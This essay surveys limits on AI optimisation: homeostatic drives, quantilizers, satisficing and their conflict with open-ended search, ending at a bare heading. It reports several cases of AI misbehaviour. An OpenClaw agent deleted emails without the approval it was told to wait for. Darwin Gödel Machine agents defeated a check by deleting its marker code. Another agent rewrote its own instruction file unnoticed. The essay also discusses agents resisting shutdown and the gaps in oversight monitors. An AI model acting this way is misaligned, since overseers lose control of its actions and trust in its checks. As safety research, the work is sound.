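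Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher in Estonia, thinks several balanced drives are a better model for safe AI than a single quantity to maximize. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, written with Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, he argues that an agent has less to gain from going to extremes when its goal has an optimal range. Too much of something is bad for such a goal itself, not just for the agent's other goals. He recommends diminishing returns for goals that have no natural limit, such as earning money. Each additional unit is then worth less than the one before, though the agent is never completely satisfied.

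The regulated quantity can be outside the agent's own body, such as a patient's blood sugar. An agent that kept blood sugar in range would not try to push it ever lower.

A set point limits how much an agent wants to consume, but it doesn't clearly limit how much control the agent wants. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an animal that learned to warm itself when it received a signal that came before a temperature-lowering injection of alcohol. This kind of anticipation is useful, but a much more capable agent might anticipate shortages years ahead and seize a food supply that it would never eat. It might also resist shutdown if it expected to drift away from its set points afterwards. Bostrom's objection about certainty therefore also applies here. Having several drives helps if securing one supply means neglecting another, but it helps less if the agent is powerful enough to secure them all.

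A set point does not guarantee that a quantity stays near its target. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) gives the example of fever, in which the body lets its temperature rise to fight an infection. An agent that plans ahead may similarly accept a large deviation now to avoid a larger total deviation later.

A satisfied agent has little reason to look for anything better, which limits its capability. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) reports that its simulated agent explored at first, but after training went straight to the resources it knew. Yoshida and colleagues answer that needs recur and that an agent that has found water still has to look for food. They add that researchers can combine homeostatic rewards with separate rewards for exploration.

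### Tests of language models

A separate question is whether AI systems would keep to a set point if given one. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested this with two small language models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in four simple simulations. The models answered with whole numbers, such as the amount to eat or harvest. Each model did ten runs of 100 steps in each simulation. At every step it received the rules, the current levels, its separate rewards and the full history of the run.

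| Task | Sensible behaviour | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest a resource that grows back | Harvest steadily and keep the stock high | GPT-4o mini tended to take too little, Claude 3.5 Haiku too much |
| Keep one quantity near its set point | Add enough to offset random losses | Both mostly succeeded |
| Keep two independent quantities near their set points | Do the same for each | Both sometimes drove one quantity far above its set point |
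| Divide up to 10 units per step between two goals with diminishing returns | Keep the two totals about equal | Both tended to give everything to one goal |

The failures often began after the model had performed well for a while. In one run with two quantities to control, GPT-4o mini kept both close to their set points for about 40 steps, then let one rise until it was more than 220 units too high. In the most extreme run, it kept adding until the quantity was almost 11,000 units above its set point of 100.

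The rewards did not encourage this behavior. The model earned a small reward for consumption, but lost ten points for every unit of deviation once a quantity was more than 10 units from its set point. Near the end of the extreme run, the model added 325 units in one step. Under the published formula, it earned 325 points for consumption and lost more than 100,000 for the excess. The model could not remove units, so the sensible response was to stop adding them and wait.

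The task with diminishing returns had a similar result. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku raised one total from 110 to 1,076 and the other only from 120 to 154. By the benchmark's logarithmic formula, this earned about 254 points, while an even split would have earned about 337. The benchmark also imposed a penalty for imbalance, which reached 460 points in the last step alone. Both models did better when told in the instructions that balance was beneficial, but they still sometimes failed.

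Pihlakas and Kuriakose think the models may fall back on maximizing a single quantity when uncertain. They also suggest a simpler explanation, that the models continue patterns in their own earlier answers. The extreme run fits this second explanation well. Over several steps, GPT-4o mini answered 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35, and near the end it was still adding five each time. In a run with diminishing returns, it changed its division of the ten units from 5 and 5 to 4 and 6, then 3 and 7, until it reached 0 and 10 and stayed there. These answers look more like the continuation of a number series than an attempt to get as much as possible. Running the tests without the history of earlier answers could help separate the two explanations.

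The researchers looked for failures by hand and published no overall failure rates, so the results don't show how common the failures were. The models are also several generations old. The experiment tested whether models follow limits described to them, not whether training an agent with homeostatic rewards would make it respect its limits. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest training models with rewards that favour balance, but they did not test this. The results do show that a model can handle one set point and still lose control of two, even when the two are independent.

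### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, took a different approach in a paper presented in 2016. Her quantilizer can have an ordinary goal without any limit, such as making money. What it limits is the search for the best action:

1. The designer supplies a trusted distribution, which gives the probability of each possible action. It could describe what a careful human trader would do.
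2. The quantilizer ranks the actions by their expected utility.
3. It keeps the highest-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the trusted distribution.
4. It picks one of them at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

With 1,000 equally likely actions and q = 0.01, the quantilizer picks one of the ten best. Each of these had a probability of 0.1% and now has a probability of 10%, which is 100 times as high. In general, if P(a) is the trusted probability of action a and Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer chooses it, then

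Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q.

This gives a bound on harm. Let c(a) be the harm that an action causes, measured so that it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all the actions gives

Σₐ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σₐ P(a)c(a).

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. If a careful trader has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a crash and q = 0.01, the quantilizer's chance is at most one in ten thousand.

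The trading example reaches this limit exactly. The best 1% of the trusted distribution includes price manipulation, which has a probability of 0.000001, and the rest of that 1% is buying shares. The quantilizer therefore manipulates prices with a probability of 0.000001/0.01 = 0.0001. Otherwise, it buys shares and earns 5, more than the human trader's average of about 3.2.

The trusted distribution only has to make harmful plans rare, so the designer doesn't need to know which plans are harmful, or even what kinds of harm are possible. By contrast, Heitzig's safety criteria have to describe in some way what a safe policy looks like.

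Ortega and Braun describe another agent that starts from a trusted or habitual distribution. It trades expected utility against the effort of moving away from its habits, and chooses each action with a probability proportional to

P(a)e^(βU(a)).

The parameter β determines how hard the agent optimizes. At β = 0, it follows its habits, and as β grows it approaches a maximizer. The agent resembles a quantilizer, but it has no equivalent of the quantilizer's 1/q bound, which holds for every utility function. In the trading example, the agent manipulates prices about 1.6% of the time at β = 0.1 and 99.6% of the time at β = 0.2. A high enough profit estimate can lead it to choose almost any action, however rare. In a quantilizer, an estimated profit of a billion has no more effect than one of 100, because only the ranking of actions matters.

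The bound depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. If human traders manipulated prices once in 1,000 decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could do so once in ten. If the harm is severe enough, even a chance of one in ten thousand may be too high. The bound also applies to a single choice, so the expected harm can add up over many choices.

The same inequality also limits a quantilizer's capability. If a trader would think of a brilliant and harmless plan once in a billion decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will choose it at most once in ten million. Defenders reply that many tasks don't need such plans, and that an agent that consistently worked as well as the best 1% of careful professionals would be very useful. A designer who wants a more capable agent can lower q and accept more risk. But at q = 0.000001, the trading program always manipulates prices, as a maximizer would.

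A real quantilizer also couldn't rank every possible action. A practical substitute is to draw 100 plans from the trusted distribution and use the best, much like drawing balls from Ortega and Braun's urn. No plan is then more than 100 times as likely as before, so the same bound applies. But the designer still needs a model of careful human behaviour that is accurate about things people almost never do. If the model gives price manipulation ten times its real probability among human traders, the bound on the chance of a crash is also ten times as high.

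## Where do the two aims conflict?

Satisficing, homeostasis and quantilization each limit a single agent. Open-endedness is a property of a whole process, which may produce thousands of agents or, like Picbreeder, none. Limiting either the agents or the process therefore doesn't necessarily limit the other. Whether the two aims conflict depends mostly on whether the limit applies to the agents or the process.

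### Four places for a limit

| Where the limit applies | Example | Does it end the process? |
|---|---|---|
| Search process | The program stops once it has produced an AI that passes the Turing test | Yes |
| Selection rule | A network can reproduce if it solves at least one maze | No |
| Agents | A robot stops collecting food at its set point | Not by itself |
| Resources | The program has a budget of processor time | Only if the budget covers the whole run |

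A process limited to a million processor hours in total must stop once it has used them, but one limited to 1,000 hours a day can continue indefinitely. Life on Earth, for example, has kept producing new species for billions of years on a fairly steady daily supply of sunlight.

Memory is a stricter limit in theory. A computer with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so a program with no random or outside input must eventually repeat itself. But even 300 bits allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Programs stop producing interesting things long before they exhaust their states, as AdA did after about a month.

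### Three levels of incentive

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) examines a closely related conflict between creativity and control. It doesn't discuss satiable agents, so a comparison with them must also draw on the separate literature on limiting agents. The paper's analysis distinguishes three levels, illustrated with biological evolution.

The ideal objective is what the experimenter really wants, which normally includes not causing harm. Evolution has no experimenter, so Ecoffet and colleagues treat evolution as if someone had started it to produce beneficial general intelligence.

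Explicit incentives are the selection pressure that drives the search. Evolution requires organisms to survive and reproduce. It doesn't require them to be intelligent, let alone beneficially so, but it still produced human minds.

Agent incentives are what the agents produced by the search come to pursue. Ecoffet and colleagues use human desires as an example. Hunger made our ancestors eat and sexual desire made them reproduce, so both helped to meet evolution's explicit incentives. But people pursue these desires for their own sake, and birth control lets them satisfy sexual desire without reproducing. Ecoffet and colleagues also point out that obesity and drug addiction kill more people in rich countries than starvation does.

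In an ordinary search, the explicit incentive is usually a direct translation of the ideal objective. For example, a designer who wants an accurate image classifier rewards accuracy. In an open-ended search, the incentive is more like a guess about which conditions will lead to valuable discoveries. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to someone who regulates an economy but can't choose its products. They expect this indirectness to make open-ended search harder to control.

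A limit can apply to an agent's own incentives (such as a set point for food), to the explicit incentives (such as a minimal criterion), or to the ideal objective. A person who would be content with one general AI has a satiable ideal objective, and Clune's suggestion of stopping at the Turing test would suit that person. The agent level matters only if the agents pursue something. Ecoffet and colleagues apply it only to agents that can learn, so it may not cover POET's walkers, whose networks stay fixed while they cross a course.

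### When a process settles down

The two aims conflict most clearly when the whole process has a set point. Suppose a heating system brings a room to exactly 20 degrees and keeps it there. An observer who then stopped learning would predict every later temperature correctly. The process therefore fails the novelty condition, which requires some later artifact to be harder to predict. Adding an independent random fluctuation every minute would not help, because the readings would then resemble television static.

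There is a technical exception. Suppose that each minute, the room keeps about 71% of its deviation from 20 degrees and also receives a random disturbance with a variance of 0.5. If an observer knows this rule and predicts the temperature n minutes ahead, the expected squared error is

1 − 2⁻ⁿ.

This loss rises towards 1 without reaching it. That meets both of Hughes and colleagues' conditions, because neither requires a minimum increase. Conditions that required a noticeable increase would exclude the thermostat.

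A set point conflicts with open-endedness only if it governs the artifacts. A scientist's body temperature stays close to 37°C while her papers keep changing. A set point for her output would end her work if she were content with 100 papers in total. But if she were content with one new paper a month, her appetite for papers would return every month and she could keep writing new ones indefinitely.

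Safety researchers value set points partly because they make an agent predictable, and novelty seems to rule out predictability. Sheth and colleagues argue that a fixed reward at least lets an overseer work out which outcomes are likely, whereas an open-ended system has no such stabilizing objective. But an observer who can't predict the next artifact can still be confident that it will be harmless, as with an endless series of crossword puzzles. Sheth and colleagues accept that novelty and learnability alone don't imply misalignment. They define an artifact's risk separately, as the harm the observer expects from it, and worry that this risk may rise as the artifacts change.

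### Quantilizers that build on their own output

A quantilizer is only as safe as its trusted distribution. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) takes this distribution from recordings of people performing a task. The recordings are fixed before the quantilizer starts.

Open-ended search, by contrast, stores its discoveries and builds on them. Suppose a quantilizer did this too, so that its choices in one round became the trusted distribution for the next. If P is the original distribution and Qₙ describes the choices in round n, each round can make an action up to 1/q times as likely as before. After n rounds,

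Qₙ(a) ≤ P(a)/qⁿ.

The numbers in this table are illustrative, not published results. They are based on q = 0.01 and a one-in-a-million chance of harm under the original distribution.

| Round | Upper limit on the chance of harm |
|---|---:|
| Original distribution | 0.000001 |
| 1 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 1 |

A limit of 1 rules nothing out, because no probability can be higher. A larger q only delays the round at which the limit reaches 1. With q = 0.5, the limit stays below 1 for 19 rounds.

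The trading program would reach the limit in every round, because manipulating prices earns more than any other plan. By the third round, it would manipulate prices every time. Taking the best 1% three times in a row is equivalent to taking the best millionth once, as long as the ranking stays the same. Many cases would turn out better. If the harmful plans rank low, the first round removes them, and a search that ranks plans by novelty may not favour the same harmful plan in each round.

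In the discussion below *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, one reader proposes this kind of feedback, with a model that continues to train on its own output. The model could always imitate the research of "a pretty good biologist" while its standard for pretty good research gradually rose. The reader doesn't know whether this would be safer than asking directly for superhuman research. The post's author finds it slightly better, but thinks a gradual path could still lead from an average human to a very dangerous model.

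A designer could treat a whole sequence of decisions as a single choice, as Carey does for his experiments, so that the factor 1/q applies only once. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to sequences of decisions when the number of possible situations is finite. But an open-ended process creates situations that nobody has listed, and no human has demonstrated a sequence of decisions that never ends.

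Open-ended search also has to reach things that were impossible at the start, but a quantilizer never chooses an action that has zero probability in its trusted distribution. Carey presents a theorem of Taylor's showing that there is no limit on how badly a strategy may perform if it can choose even one action that never occurs in the demonstrations. A program that makes random changes to its discoveries tries such actions all the time.

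Carey's results show that the guarantee on a quantilizer's overall performance holds even if some actions are much worse than their scores suggest, but only if there is a limit on how much better they can be. This is a problem for open-endedness because a stepping stone is often much better than its score suggests. Suppose careful researchers spend half their time on unpromising projects with an average hidden benefit of 1,000, and half on promising ones with an average hidden cost of 1,000, so that the hidden effects cancel out. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 would choose only the promising projects, which doubles the expected hidden cost and removes the benefits that offset it.

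*When to use quantilization* says that quantilization is suitable only if the AI doesn't make very large hidden benefits less frequent. For a fully general, autonomous task, it suggests assuming that hidden benefits and harms have no limit. Under that assumption, only exact imitation of the demonstrations has a guarantee.

Carey's experiments show that quantilizers can still be useful in closed tasks. He gave programs a deliberately faulty score in three simulations. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forwards, although its real task was to stay upright and travel. Programs that maximized the faulty scores did badly at the real tasks, and the quantilizers did better in all three. But the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation in two, including a pinball game, the only task where the guarantee applied. All three tasks used a fixed set of recordings, so the experiments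 didn't test what happens when a quantilizer learns from itself.

### Satiable organisms in an unending process

Evolution shows that an unending process does not need insatiable agents. Animals stop eating when they are full and drinking when they are no longer thirsty, yet new species keep appearing. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) gives the example of a simple bacterium, which has to regulate its temperature, its acidity and its balance of water and salts. Each is a constraint to satisfy rather than a quantity to maximize.

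Evolution has no set point, although the organisms in it have many. It produces novelty through imperfect copying and selection over many generations, which does not require any bacterium to want something new. An organism's needs also return after it satisfies them, and other organisms change the conditions under which it has to satisfy them next time.

This proves that the combination is possible, but not that it is safe. Ecoffet and colleagues mention the cane toads that people released in Australia to control a pest, which caused ecological havoc and didn't solve the problem. Animals with limited appetites can still cause such a disaster if they multiply. If a population doubles ten times, its total appetite grows 1,024-fold, even though each member wants no more than before. Limiting each agent therefore limits the whole process only if something also limits the number of agents.

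A set point also suits a particular environment. Human hunger worked well when food was scarce but works less well now, as obesity rates show. Ecoffet and colleagues treat this as a robustness problem, a failure that appears when conditions differ from those in training. The problem is especially difficult for open-ended search, because programs like POET change the environment on purpose. A set point that keeps an agent moderate in one environment may be harmful or irrelevant 1,000 environments later.

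### Minimal criteria and satisficing

Some open-ended algorithms already contain a satisficing rule called a minimal criterion. As with a satisficer's threshold, exceeding it earns no reward. Lehman and Stanley proposed the idea for novelty search in *Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction*, where they argued that all successful organisms meet the same minimal criteria of survival and reproduction, and that natural evolution keeps finding new ways to meet them.

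Hamidi and Deacon connect this to Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1956 that organisms adapt well enough to "satisfice" but do not, in general, "optimize". They think novelty search and minimal criteria turn his remark into a working method. They also see a homeostatic drive as a kind of minimal criterion, because an organism dies if its temperature or acidity leaves a certain range.

Simon's decision maker stops searching once it finds an option that meets its threshold. A minimal criterion is also a threshold, but it only determines which candidates may reproduce, and the search continues no matter how many meet it.

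A threshold also doesn't make the accepted candidates mild. *Soft optimizer*, an article on agents that limit their own effort, describes an AI whose utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, and warns that such a goal doesn't necessarily make the AI's behaviour mild, or even allow it to be. A minimal criterion in a search has a similar weakness. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept any agent that could still edit code, including agents that used this ability to disable a check.

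### Different objections to maximizing

Researchers in both fields object to the single-minded pursuit of one quantity. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes SatisfIA, a project that develops agents whose goals are constraints to fulfil instead of functions to maximize. These goals are therefore closer to a minimal criterion than to a fitness function.

Lehman and Stanley worry that a maximizer will get stuck and miss its goal, while safety researchers have the nearly opposite worry that it will succeed at the wrong goal. A robot that stops in a dead end because its score rewards straight-line progress is an example of the first problem, but it would not alarm safety researchers.

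The two aims also lead to different replacements for maximizing an objective. In the trading example, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 manipulates prices once in 10,000 decisions, because careful traders almost never do. Novelty search might give price manipulation a high score because it is so rare. Carey acknowledges that designers sometimes value this sort of creativity, and mentions simulated creatures that were supposed to evolve fast walking but grew long legs and fell over. This is a failure if the designer wants a walker, but another discovery if the aim is to collect different ways of moving.

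Hamidi and Deacon argue formally that some biological goals can't be expressed as a single reward to maximize. Suppose a day of foraging brings an animal 10 units of food and a 2% risk of death, while a day in its burrow brings neither. If the animal wants as much food as possible at an average risk of 1% a day, it should forage on a random half of the days. But an agent that maximizes the expected value of a single reward always has a best policy that involves no randomness. Hamidi and Deacon conclude that no such reward can represent the animal's goal.

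The argument distinguishes this animal from a simple reward maximizer, but the animal is still not satiable. It takes as much food as its limit on risk allows, and it would forage more often if foraging became safer. An agent that doesn't maximize a single reward can therefore still want more without end.

Sheth and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off between safety, speed and novelty, in which improving any two makes the third worse. They call the trade-off structural but support it with examples, not a proof. Even if they are right, the trade-off only rules out maximizing all three at once. A designer who wanted enough of each, as a satisficer would, might still get it.

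### Does selection remove agents that stop?

Satiable agents could appear in an open-ended process and then die out. *Creativity in Evolution* describes artificial worlds in which individuals compete for a limited resource, such as memory or processor time. Selection favours those that outcompete their neighbours, so how much is enough for an individual depends on how much its neighbours take.

Suppose some foragers stop at 10 units of food and others continue to 12, and all leave offspring in proportion to the food they collect. If the greedy foragers start as 1% of the population, they become a majority after 26 generations and about 99% after 50, even if the satiable foragers always collect their 10 units.

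The calculation assumes that extra food leads to extra offspring. If an animal can use only 10 units and risks meeting a predator while it looks for more, satiable foragers will leave more descendants. This is probably why so many bodily drives have a set point. Extra processor time will not kill a program the way too much water or heat can kill an animal. Selection may therefore preserve satiation for bodily needs but remove it for resources useful in competition.

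Whether the two aims conflict also depends on the selection rule. In Chromaria, Soros and colleagues deliberately left out explicit competition. Every creature that finds ground matching its own colours joins a queue of up to 100 parents and eventually has offspring. The standard threshold is a match of 87.5%, and a closer match brings no advantage. A creature that stopped at 87.5% would be neither better nor worse off, so selection wouldn't preserve the tendency to stop, and random changes could gradually erase it.

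Competition can return even when the rule is pass-or-fail. Soros and colleagues give the example of Polyworld, an artificial world where creatures have to live long enough to mate. They can kill one another for food, which makes survival harder, so meeting the same criterion takes more effort.

Scarcity doesn't always favour greed. A later version of the maze program by Brant and Stanley limited how many networks could reproduce by solving any one maze. A network gained nothing by solving a crowded maze more efficiently, but it could reproduce by solving a different one. Hamidi and Deacon similarly note that organisms in nature often escape competition by finding a new niche, and they quote Lehman and Stanley's remark that "grass does not preclude grasshoppers". Grasshoppers still compete with each other, though, so satiation is more likely to survive in an empty niche than in a crowded one.

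The Darwin Gödel Machine shows how selection by score might affect satiable agents. Before the adjustment for offspring, its formula gives a weight of 0.5 to an agent that solves 50% of the tasks and about 0.95 to one that solves 80%. An agent content with solving half the tasks would therefore become a parent about half as often as the other, which puts strong pressure on mediocre agents to improve. The pressure is very weak above 80%, since even a score just below 100% would raise the weight only to about 0.99.

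People can also select for restraint. Ecoffet and colleagues cite an experiment in which breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, which suggests that deliberate selection can change an agent's temperament quickly. But a breeder can see whether a fox bites, and it is much harder to observe whether an agent has had enough or has stopped only because it sees no opportunity to get more.

All of this is inferred from how these systems choose parents. Neither Chromaria nor the maze experiments gave their agents a drive that could be satisfied, so their results don't show in which direction selection would change such a drive.

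An agent that rewrites itself may lose its limits even without competition. Tětek and colleagues' result about slightly imperfect choices is a parallel, although their agents make mistakes and are not deliberately limited. With ε = 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.9, as before, the possible loss eventually reaches 10. With the same numbers, agents that optimize perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function never lose more than 0.2, because they have no reason to change themselves in ways that look worse to them. In this model, perfect optimization keeps an agent's goal stable, and weakening the optimization removes that protection. A designer who limits an agent that can modify itself therefore also has to protect the limit.

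### Should agents outgrow their incentives?

Ecoffet and colleagues think it may be desirable for agents to outgrow the explicit incentives of the search that produced them, because humans outgrew the incentives of evolution. Reason evolved because it helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but people now use it to question their own desires and to build institutions with other purposes. If we organized society only to maximize our descendants, we would have to give up much of our art, friendship and justice as inefficient. Ecoffet and colleagues conclude that nearly everything of moral worth comes from humanity's departure from evolution's incentives.

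The argument has some force against the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary superintelligence that turns the planet into paperclips while fully understanding that this is trivial. An agent that could reconsider its goal might give it up. If designers always give agents slightly faulty goals, an agent that can never depart from them is dangerous too.

Alignment researchers fear this same ability to abandon a trivial goal, because nothing guarantees that the new goal will be better. According to the orthogonality thesis, an agent with any level of intelligence can have almost any goal, and Ecoffet and colleagues think the thesis has fairly strong philosophical support. The agent could therefore adopt another trivial goal, or a cruel one. For this reason, much alignment work aims to match an agent's incentives to human ones and to detect when they diverge.

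We approve of humans outgrowing the incentives evolution gave them because we are the ones who outgrew them. Someone who had started evolution to produce as many descendants as possible would consider birth control a serious failure, and the designers of an AI would be in that person's position. Sheth and colleagues use the same history as a warning, pointing out that people crave sugar and don't value their genetic fitness for its own sake.

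Ecoffet and colleagues write that the safety of general AI produced by open-ended search may depend on whether the agents share human values, or at least respect the moral worth of humans. They raise the possibility of moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true. If it is correct, intelligent agents might reach the same moral conclusions as people by reasoning. But philosophers disagree about moral realism, and an agent could know what is right without caring about it.

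Satiable drives could make it less dangerous for an agent to abandon its original goal, since it might pursue a bad new goal only up to a point. That protection lasts only if the agent keeps the drives. An agent able to question its original goal could also question its limits, and people override their own limits when they keep eating after they are full.

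## Can open-ended search be limited without ending it?

An agent may outgrow its limits, and an open-ended process may change so much that earlier safety checks no longer apply to it. Sheth and colleagues regard this as the central difficulty.

### A safety judgment that expires

In their notation, h(A) is the harm that an artifact A causes, which is never negative, and Mₜ is the observer's model of the process at time t. The estimated risk of a future artifact is the harm that the observer expects from it at time t:

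Rₜ(A) = E[h(A) | Mₜ].

The observer accepts an artifact if this risk is at most some threshold ε. Now let A be an artifact that appears after time t, and B one that appears later still. A safety certificate fails if

Rₜ(A) ≤ ε and Rₜ(B) > ε.

Suppose harm runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01. In January, an overseer estimates a risk of 0.001 for February's artifact and 0.05 for December's. The condition holds, so approving February's artifact would not justify letting the process run all year.

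The formula covers only part of the worry behind it. Both estimates use what the overseer knows in January, so she already expects December's artifact to be dangerous and can plan to stop in November. It would be worse if she estimated December's risk at 0.005 in January and raised that estimate to 0.05 only in November, after seeing how the process had changed. To cover that case, the formula would have to compare estimates of the same artifact made at time t and a later time s: Rₜ(B) ≤ ε and Rₛ(B) > ε.

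The condition is also not specific to open-endedness. A program that prints nine recipes, then instructions for making nerve gas, and then stops meets it.

Learnability helps the overseer somewhat. In the earlier example where the expected loss is T − t, the loss on an artifact 1,000 steps ahead is 1,000. But an overseer who updates her model after every artifact has a loss of 1 on the next one, however long the process runs. The definition doesn't guarantee that this loss stays constant. A loss of T² − t² also satisfies both conditions, and then the loss on the next artifact is 2t + 1, which grows from 3 after one artifact to 201 after a hundred. An overseer who checks repeatedly can therefore keep up with some open-ended processes but not others.

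### Evidence from agents in use

Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that fully open-ended systems are not yet widely used, but think some recent agents show early signs of the problem. Several of their examples involve OpenClaw, an agent that people can run on their own computers and connect to their email and other software.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, asked the AI agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails she should archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. It deleted hundreds without her approval. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. This setup had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to compress its record of the session, and Yue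 says it lost her instruction to wait for approval in the process.

The incident shows that weeks of good behaviour in a small test may not carry over to a larger task. But the agent wasn't producing anything novel, and an agent with a fixed, narrow job could lose an instruction in the same way. The diagnosis is also Yue's own, and she wasn't sure she had removed every instruction telling the agent to be proactive.

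Another OpenClaw agent reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to SOUL.md, a file that guides its behaviour, and nobody noticed the resulting drift for two weeks. This case is closer to the problem in the formula, because a check on the first day would not have covered the agent as it was two weeks later. Sheth and colleagues take the case from a guide to agent permissions by CrewClaw and don't say whether the new instructions did any harm.

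Their other examples are weaker. Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 of its agents for a month, and Sheth and colleagues cite it as evidence that agents drift in response to incentives. However, it isn't clear how much of the activity is real interaction. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that it may be largely a thin imitation of human conversation. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) mentions a continuing debate about human presence on the site, so some of the drift could come from people.

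Sheth and colleagues also mention an audit that found 512 vulnerabilities in ClawHub, where OpenClaw's users share add-on skills. Kaspersky's *Don’t get pinched*, which they cite, seems to describe an audit of OpenClaw itself. That audit rated eight of the vulnerabilities critical. In either case, the number is better evidence about software security than about open-endedness.

Experiments on agents that learn from their own output provide better evidence. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that models became less safe after training on data they had generated, even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Agents that relied on memories of past tasks also became less safe, and a countermeasure did not fully restore their safety. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, lists the tools that agents make and the workflows they follow as two more sources of this decline.

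*SEABench* (2026) objects that earlier work compared evolved agents with unevolved ones only in aggregate. Aggregate comparisons can't show that self-evolution, rather than chance or some other factor, caused a particular failure. This makes the failures harder to explain and prevent, but an unexplained decline still matters to someone who approved the agent before it changed.

### Forked runs

In 2020, Ecoffet and colleagues proposed an experiment that could help separate chance from other causes in open-ended search. Researchers would run a search for a fixed time, save its state, and continue from there in several independent copies with different random numbers. Similar artifacts across the copies would mean that their shared history largely determined the outcome, while very different artifacts would mean that chance played a large part.

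The proposal borrows from a debate in biology about whether evolution would produce human-level intelligence again if it started over. Ecoffet and colleagues describe the biological evidence as inconclusive so far. They cite some early work on chance and history in evolutionary algorithms, but that work did not examine safety. They report no forked runs of their own.

Estimating a small risk this way would take many copies. If each copy has a probability p of producing something dangerous within a month, the probability that none of n copies does so is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 14% risk per copy, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of 20 copies produced anything dangerous. To rule out a risk of 1% with the same confidence, researchers would need about 300 copies. A full run of the original POET takes about 61,000 core-hours, so 300 would take more than 18 million. Shorter forks would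 use less compute, but they would show less about what happens later.

Researchers could also use forks to measure the effects of a limit by adding it to half of the copies and comparing how much harm and how many new artifacts each half produces.

### Budgets and time horizons

A fixed budget of computation is probably the easiest limit to enforce, because the owner of the computer doesn't have to understand the artifacts. The budget limits how long the process runs, and so how many artifacts it can produce, but it also prevents all the novelty that would have come later. Until the budget runs out, the process can still be finitely open-ended, as AdA was.

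If each artifact has an independent probability p of being dangerous, the probability that at least one of N artifacts is dangerous is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If the risk per artifact is p = 0.000001, the cumulative risk is about 0.1% after 1,000 artifacts, 10% after 100,000 and 63% after a million. A smaller budget lowers the risk but may also end the search before it finds anything useful. Sheth and colleagues cite FunSearch, a DeepMind program that uses a language model to evolve code, which needed about a million iterations to discover a new rule for packing items into bins.

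The calculation assumes that p stays the same, which may not be true. Clune warned in 2019 that a new combination of components could suddenly start an open-ended process using an amount of computation that had previously achieved little. He thought this was unlikely to happen soon and expected to see signs of progress first. But if he is right that it could happen, a computing budget that was safe for one program could be far too large for the next.

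Sheth and colleagues suggest another kind of budget, which limits how much each artifact can differ from the last. This needn't end the process. If the expected loss is T − t, for example, the loss on the next artifact is always 1, so a limit of 2 would never be reached, although the artifacts could still change greatly over time. The limit gives overseers time to learn but does not determine where the process goes. A small change can also be harmful. For instance, a Darwin Gödel Machine agent defeated a check by deleting the code that produced the check's markers.

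A limit on the total complexity of an artifact does end the process eventually, because it leaves only a finite number of possible artifacts.

### Human selection and models of preference

On Picbreeder, people selected the parents of every generation of images, and the site kept producing new ones for years. A search can therefore continue to make discoveries while people control selection. But people can judge a picture in seconds, and the pictures were unlikely to hurt anyone, so Picbreeder is a poor guide to how well people would screen programs or chemicals.

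Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that people could also change a search's incentives while it runs, stop an agent that is about to cause harm, or breed the final products further. They cite an experiment in which Woolley and Stanley made novelty search more efficient by combining it with human choices, and propose testing whether human input could also make the results safer.

The main drawback of human review is the time it takes. Someone who spends ten seconds on each artifact can examine 2,880 in an eight-hour day. Checking a million artifacts would take one person 347 working days, so people would have to slow the search down or leave most of its output unchecked.

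A model that learns to predict human preferences is much faster than asking people directly. Researchers had already used such models to train individual agents, and Ecoffet and colleagues asked whether they could also guide open-ended evolution. OMNI later used a language model's judgments of what is interesting in a similar way, but its experiment didn't measure safety.

A preference model is less reliable on novel artifacts. It learns from judgments of familiar artifacts, but the search favours unfamiliar ones, so the search may keep finding cases the model scores wrongly. Sheth and colleagues recommend layered oversight, in which a monitor that takes little compute screens everything and passes suspicious cases to a more capable monitor or to people. If the first monitor passes on 1% of a million artifacts, a person can check them in three and a half days, but people will never see any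 dangerous artifacts it doesn't flag.

Hughes and colleagues point out that people can give informed guidance only if they at least partly understand the artifacts. If the artifacts become too complex for that, the process is no longer open-ended for human observers. Requiring each artifact to be understandable therefore removes little of the novelty people could have learned from, though it may exclude artifacts that would be useful without being understood. Hughes and colleagues still consider it an open problem to direct a system effectively towards an objective while keeping it open-ended.

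### Forbidden regions and selective discovery

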